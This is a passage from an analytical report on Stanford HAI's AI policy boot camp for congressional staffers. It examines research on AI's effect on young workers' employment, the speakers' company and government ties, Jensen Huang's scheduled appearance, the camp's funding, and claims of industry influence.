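Brynjolfsson has since looked for these effects in employment records from ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which he wrote with Chandar and Chen, compares workers of different ages in jobs with more and less exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to the comparison group, while older workers in the same jobs had seen no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, which supports the contrast HAI describes.

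The three economists returned to the question in August 2026 with *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. They found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while comparable employment grew from 100 to about 117. Companies can create such a gap just by hiring fewer graduates.

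The main dispute is over the cause. The 2025 study controlled for shocks that affect a whole company, but a slump can affect junior programmers more than everyone else, as it did when technology companies cut back after the pandemic hiring boom. Evidence from abroad is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible drop in total employment. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

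AI is probably part of the reason young Americans in jobs exposed to it have fallen behind, but these studies don't show how much it contributed. Staffers considering a response could start with measures that make sense whatever the cause, such as better employment data and help for people entering their first jobs. Brynjolfsson's lab now runs dashboards that track employment as companies adopt AI.

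### Education, energy, robots and government services

The education session covers personalized teaching, help for teachers, children's privacy and the risk of widening inequality. Energy used to be part of a session on climate change, but by 2026 it had its own hour on how to power AI and make it more efficient. The robotics panel covers uses such as health care and self-driving vehicles. Daniel Ho, who has worked with several government agencies, teaches the session on public services, where HAI says staff skills, infrastructure, public trust and morale matter as much as the technology.

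## The speakers and their ties to industry and government

Most of the boot camp's speakers work at Stanford, and a few come from technology companies. Some of the professors also run companies or sit on their boards, and several of the executives have roles at HAI.

### Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy

Li is the speaker most closely associated with the camp. She created ImageNet, a huge set of labeled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. It helped start the current AI boom. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, HAI scheduled her for a 45-minute fireside chat at the end of the first day with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, about what AI might do next. Li also worked at Google, as a vice president and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business, during a sabbatical that ended in 2018.

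For the 2022 keynote dinner, Stanford HAI listed Condoleezza Rice, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the law professor Daniel Ho as speakers, but not Li. She has been a regular since 2023, when HAI put her on the program with Rice. The 2024 syllabus, filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*, lists Li with Amy Zegart and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A photograph in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet shows Li and Rice at the 2025 camp with Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI. For 2026, HAI scheduled Li and Rice with Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

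In Washington, Li mainly advocates public funding for academic research. In 2021 and 2022 she served on a federal task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own. She has been warier of rules for developers. In August 2024 she argued in Fortune that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would hurt universities, small companies and open-source software. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Li helped lead the group that wrote the state's report on frontier AI policy.

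She is also chief executive of World Labs, a company she co-founded to build AI that can understand and generate three-dimensional spaces, so she has a financial interest in how Congress treats AI developers. Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have invested in World Labs, and HAI scheduled speakers from both for 2026. She supported public research funding before the company existed, so her stake in it can't be the source of that support. Her opposition to SB 1047 is harder to separate from her interests, though many academics who work with open models shared her objections.

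John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, had a smaller public role. He signed the 2022 welcome note with Li when they co-directed HAI, but HAI did not list him as a speaker in its 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026 programs. It is unclear whether he took part in 2025. By 2026 he no longer signed the welcome note.

### Executives and former officials

The table lists the main outside speakers at the industry sessions, fireside chats and keynote dinners, including moderators.

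| Camp | Outside speakers and their posts at the time |
|---|---|
| 2022 | James Manyika, senior vice president, Google; Jack Clark, co-founder, Anthropic; Rachel Gillum, vice president, Salesforce; Susan Liautaud, head of an ethics advisory firm; Vilas Dhar, president, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| 2023 | Manyika; Clark; Chloé Bakalar, chief ethicist, Meta; Heidi Roizen, partner, Threshold Ventures |
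| 2024 | Manyika, by then a president at Google and Alphabet; Gillum; Michael Kratsios, managing director, Scale AI; Navrina Singh, chief executive, Credo AI; Sarah Guo, founder, Conviction; DJ Patil, partner, GreatPoint Ventures; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president, Carnegie Endowment |
| 2025 (partial) | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer, OpenAI |
| 2026 (scheduled) | Jensen Huang, chief executive, Nvidia; Guo; Matt Perault, head of AI policy, Andreessen Horowitz; Andy Song, senior director, Google DeepMind |

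HAI seems to find many of these people through its own network. All five people on the 2022 industry panel had a Stanford connection. Dhar, Liautaud and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, sat on HAI's advisory council. Clark co-chaired the committee that steers the AI Index, and Gillum was affiliated with a Stanford lab that studies immigration. Two other speakers, Manyika and Rice, were also on the advisory council.

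In the first three years, HAI mostly chose executives whose jobs involved ethics or oversight. Gillum's team at Salesforce tried to keep customers from using its products to violate human rights, and Singh's company sells software for managing AI risks. The 2026 panel instead had two people from investment firms and one from Google DeepMind. Perault runs Andreessen Horowitz's AI policy strategy and helps the companies it invests in deal with AI policy. HAI still said in its description that panelists would discuss how to ensure "ethical business practices".

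Most of the government experience at the camp comes from former officials. Rice was secretary of state until 2009, Patil was the first U.S. chief data scientist, and Colin Kahl left the Pentagon in 2023. HAI does not seem to have scheduled any full-time federal official in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2026. A few speakers served the government part-time. Manyika was vice chair of the National AI Advisory Committee in 2022 and 2023, Ho was a member in 2022, and Oriana Skylar Mastro was in the Air Force Reserve. Huang joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2026.

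Kratsios's career shows how quickly these labels can go out of date. He was US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, then joined Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. When he spoke in 2024, he was also a fellow at HAI. The next year he returned to the White House to direct its science and technology office. The syllabus filed with the House included his job at Scale AI, but Stanford HAI's public list of the 2024 speakers described him only as the former chief technology officer.

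### Did Jensen Huang appear?

Huang's appearance is unconfirmed because HAI printed the 2026 booklet before the event. HAI's program page has no video of the 2026 dinner, but this is weak evidence that he did not appear, because the page still describes the 2026 camp as a future event.

Huang's place on the program matters in any case, because Nvidia's sales depend on decisions in Washington. On December 3, 2026, less than four months after the camp, he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on export controls, the rules that limit which chips American companies may sell abroad. Senators from both parties questioned him about Nvidia chips that may have reached China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026,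 *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of risking security to raise profits.

The 2026 class included a lawyer for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose work covers the same issues. An evening with Huang could be useful to a staffer like that. Huang knows the chip business as well as anyone, and staffers could ask him about the weak points in his case for exports.

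But none of the other scheduled speakers had an obvious reason to press Huang on where Nvidia's chips go. The dinner's theme was "The New American Industrial Era", and HAI's description focuses on how companies can design and assemble AI systems in the United States. Wald was to moderate. In an interview at Nvidia published by the Hoover Institution, which Rice directs, she told Huang they had known each other "a very long time" and both had ties to Stanford. Huang has a master's degree from the university.

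### Professors with company jobs

The 2026 agenda names 40 different speakers, not counting people who only moderate. Based on the first position HAI lists for each, 36 worked at Stanford and four at companies or investment firms. The Stanford total includes a speaker from SLAC, the national laboratory that the university runs, and Deborah Raji, whom HAI listed as an incoming fellow but who still worked at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. If Raji is counted under that employer instead, she was the only speaker from a civil society group, although HAI advertises "pioneers from civil society organizations".

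Counting main jobs understates the ties to industry. According to their biographies in the 2026 booklet, six of the 36 Stanford speakers also had a current role at a technology or defense company:

- Li runs World Labs.
- Hennessy chairs Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- H.-S. Philip Wong, an electrical engineer, advises the chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist.
- Rice is on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software.
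- Zegart is on the board of Kratos, a defense contractor.
- Sanmi Koyejo spends time at Google as part of its Brain team.

The four outside speakers bring the total to ten of 40, or a quarter. The total could be slightly too high, because Koyejo's biography may be out of date. Google merged the Brain team into Google DeepMind in 2023. The total could also be too low, because Curtis Langlotz, Nigam Shah and Russ Altman have all founded companies, and their biographies do not make clear whether they still have a role or own shares in them.

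These ties can make someone a better teacher. Wong was scheduled to speak about computer chips, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's. He can explain from experience why a new factory takes years to build and costs billions. But American subsidies and export rules strongly affect TSMC, and the session also covers national competitiveness, so staffers should know about his connection to the company as well as his expertise.

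HAI discloses these ties, but not always where staffers are most likely to look. In 2022, Hennessy's listing for the industry panel included his position at Alphabet. In 2026, his listing for the closing fireside chat about the future of AI gave only his Stanford titles, and his Alphabet role was in a biography 40 pages earlier. Li's listing for the keynote dinner similarly leaves out World Labs.

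Peter Norvig is an early example of this overlap. When he gave the camp's basic introduction to AI in 2022, he was both a fellow at HAI and a director of research at Google. Because the lecture was introductory, staffers were probably less able to question it than any other session. Nothing in the list of topics looks like an attempt to help Google.

### The recorded sessions

HAI's program page has three videos but no transcripts. The 2023 keynote, "Democracy in the Age of Algorithms", had little to do with business. Stanford HAI's syllabus for that year lists Li and Rice as the speakers, with Landay introducing them and Larry Diamond, who studies democracy, as moderator. HAI wanted them to discuss how AI spreads disinformation, how authoritarian governments use it for surveillance, and how democracies can hold up. Tech Brew reported that Rice closed the camp with a discussion of AI's effect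 on governance. The 2025 keynote was titled "Charting the Future: Open Innovation in an Era of Global AI Competition". "Open innovation" usually includes sharing research and releasing models for others to use. This was a current issue for Friar's employer, OpenAI, which had released its first openly available language models in years a week before the camp.

How useful an industry session is depends heavily on its moderator. In 2023 Rob Reich, who co-wrote *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*, moderated, and the computer scientist Chris Manning joined the executives on the panel. In 2024 the moderator was Patil, himself an investor. For 2026 HAI chose Vanessa Parli, whose job there includes managing research partnerships with companies, and the panel had no professor.

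Staffers also meet executives off camera. In the 2024 syllabus, HAI described the hour-long reception after the industry session as a chance to ask the panelists "more specific questions" and have deeper conversations. The reception may be more useful to a staffer than the panel, and it gives companies the kind of access they pay lobbyists to get.

### Who pays?

The main evidence about the camp's donors is second-hand. Nitasha Tiku reported on the camp for The Washington Post in August 2023, and a newsletter, *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023), quoted from her article. According to a summary on the website Best of AI, apparently of the same article, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid most of the cost, and Wald said his division did not take corporate money.

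The foundation is a charity that funds AI projects for the public good. Its money came from the founder of IDG, a technology publisher. The foundation's president, Dhar, moderated the 2022 industry session while serving on HAI's advisory council. He therefore helped run part of a program that the foundation is said to have funded in 2023, but it is unclear who paid for it in 2022.

The sponsor's form for the 2023 trip, filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), instead lists HAI as the only organization that paid. Both accounts could be true, since a foundation could give HAI a general grant for its policy work and HAI could then buy the plane tickets. House rules require the sponsor to disclose any money a donor gives specifically for a trip.

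The travel costs little enough that a wealthy university could cover it without help from a company. HAI reported spending $1,850.61 on each traveler in 2023, or about $52,000 in total if the amount was the same for all 28 staffers. In 2024 it reported a cost of $1,617.89 per traveler to the House Committee on Ethics. These figures leave out staff time and other costs of running the event.

Under House rules, a company that employs a lobbyist generally can't pay for a trip like this one. According to the sponsor form, such a company can host staffers only for a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging, and its lobbyists can have almost no part in planning it. Universities are exempt from these limits. Google or Nvidia therefore couldn't bring staffers to California for three days of classes, though their executives can speak to staffers Stanford brings there.

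It is less clear who funds the camp now. HAI's program page does not name an outside donor. Wald's statement is also less informative now, because in 2023 he led policy and society, and he now runs the whole institute, which has industry partnerships. HAI could settle the question by publishing the camp's donors each year.

### Does industry influence the course?

The Best of AI summary describes the 2023 camp as closely tied to industry despite its academic setting, and points to speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic. It also warns that technology companies and wealthy donors are trying to shape federal policy by changing how lawmakers understand AI. If that is right, a company gains when staffers leave the camp thinking that AI is mainly a race with China, or that only the companies that build AI understand it well enough to regulate it, even if the company never asks them for anything.

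Wald answered in VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* that HAI wanted to give staffers "the tools" to think critically. He also told the Washington Examiner, in *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp*, that the approach was multidisciplinary. The 2026 schedule supports that description. The industry session took up one of fifteen and a half hours, and doctors, lawyers, economists and engineers taught most of the rest. The material also includes plenty that companies might not like. Percy Liang criticized them for secrecy in 2022, and Jennifer King researches how they use people's data.

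One good reason to invite executives as well is that they know things about their companies' models that they do not publish. Another is that staffers will meet the companies' lobbyists in Washington anyway, and at Stanford they can ask a professor the next morning about what an executive said in the afternoon.

The clearest request to Congress in the 2026 booklet is the welcome note's call for research funding. The class included two people who worked for the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which write the spending bills. Wald has worked on research funding for years and co-wrote *Building a National AI Research Resource* in 2021. HAI can argue for research funding in general without lobbying for a particular bill. Its argument may well be right, but Stanford would benefit if Congress agreed.

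The evidence that companies control the course is weak. Few speakers work mainly for companies, and there is no good evidence that companies pay for the camp. The stronger criticism is that HAI gives executives some of the best slots and doesn't always pair them with someone likely to disagree. HAI could easily fix this by listing speakers' company roles in the schedule and adding Reich or Raji to the industry panel, since both were already coming to the 2026 camp to talk about governance.
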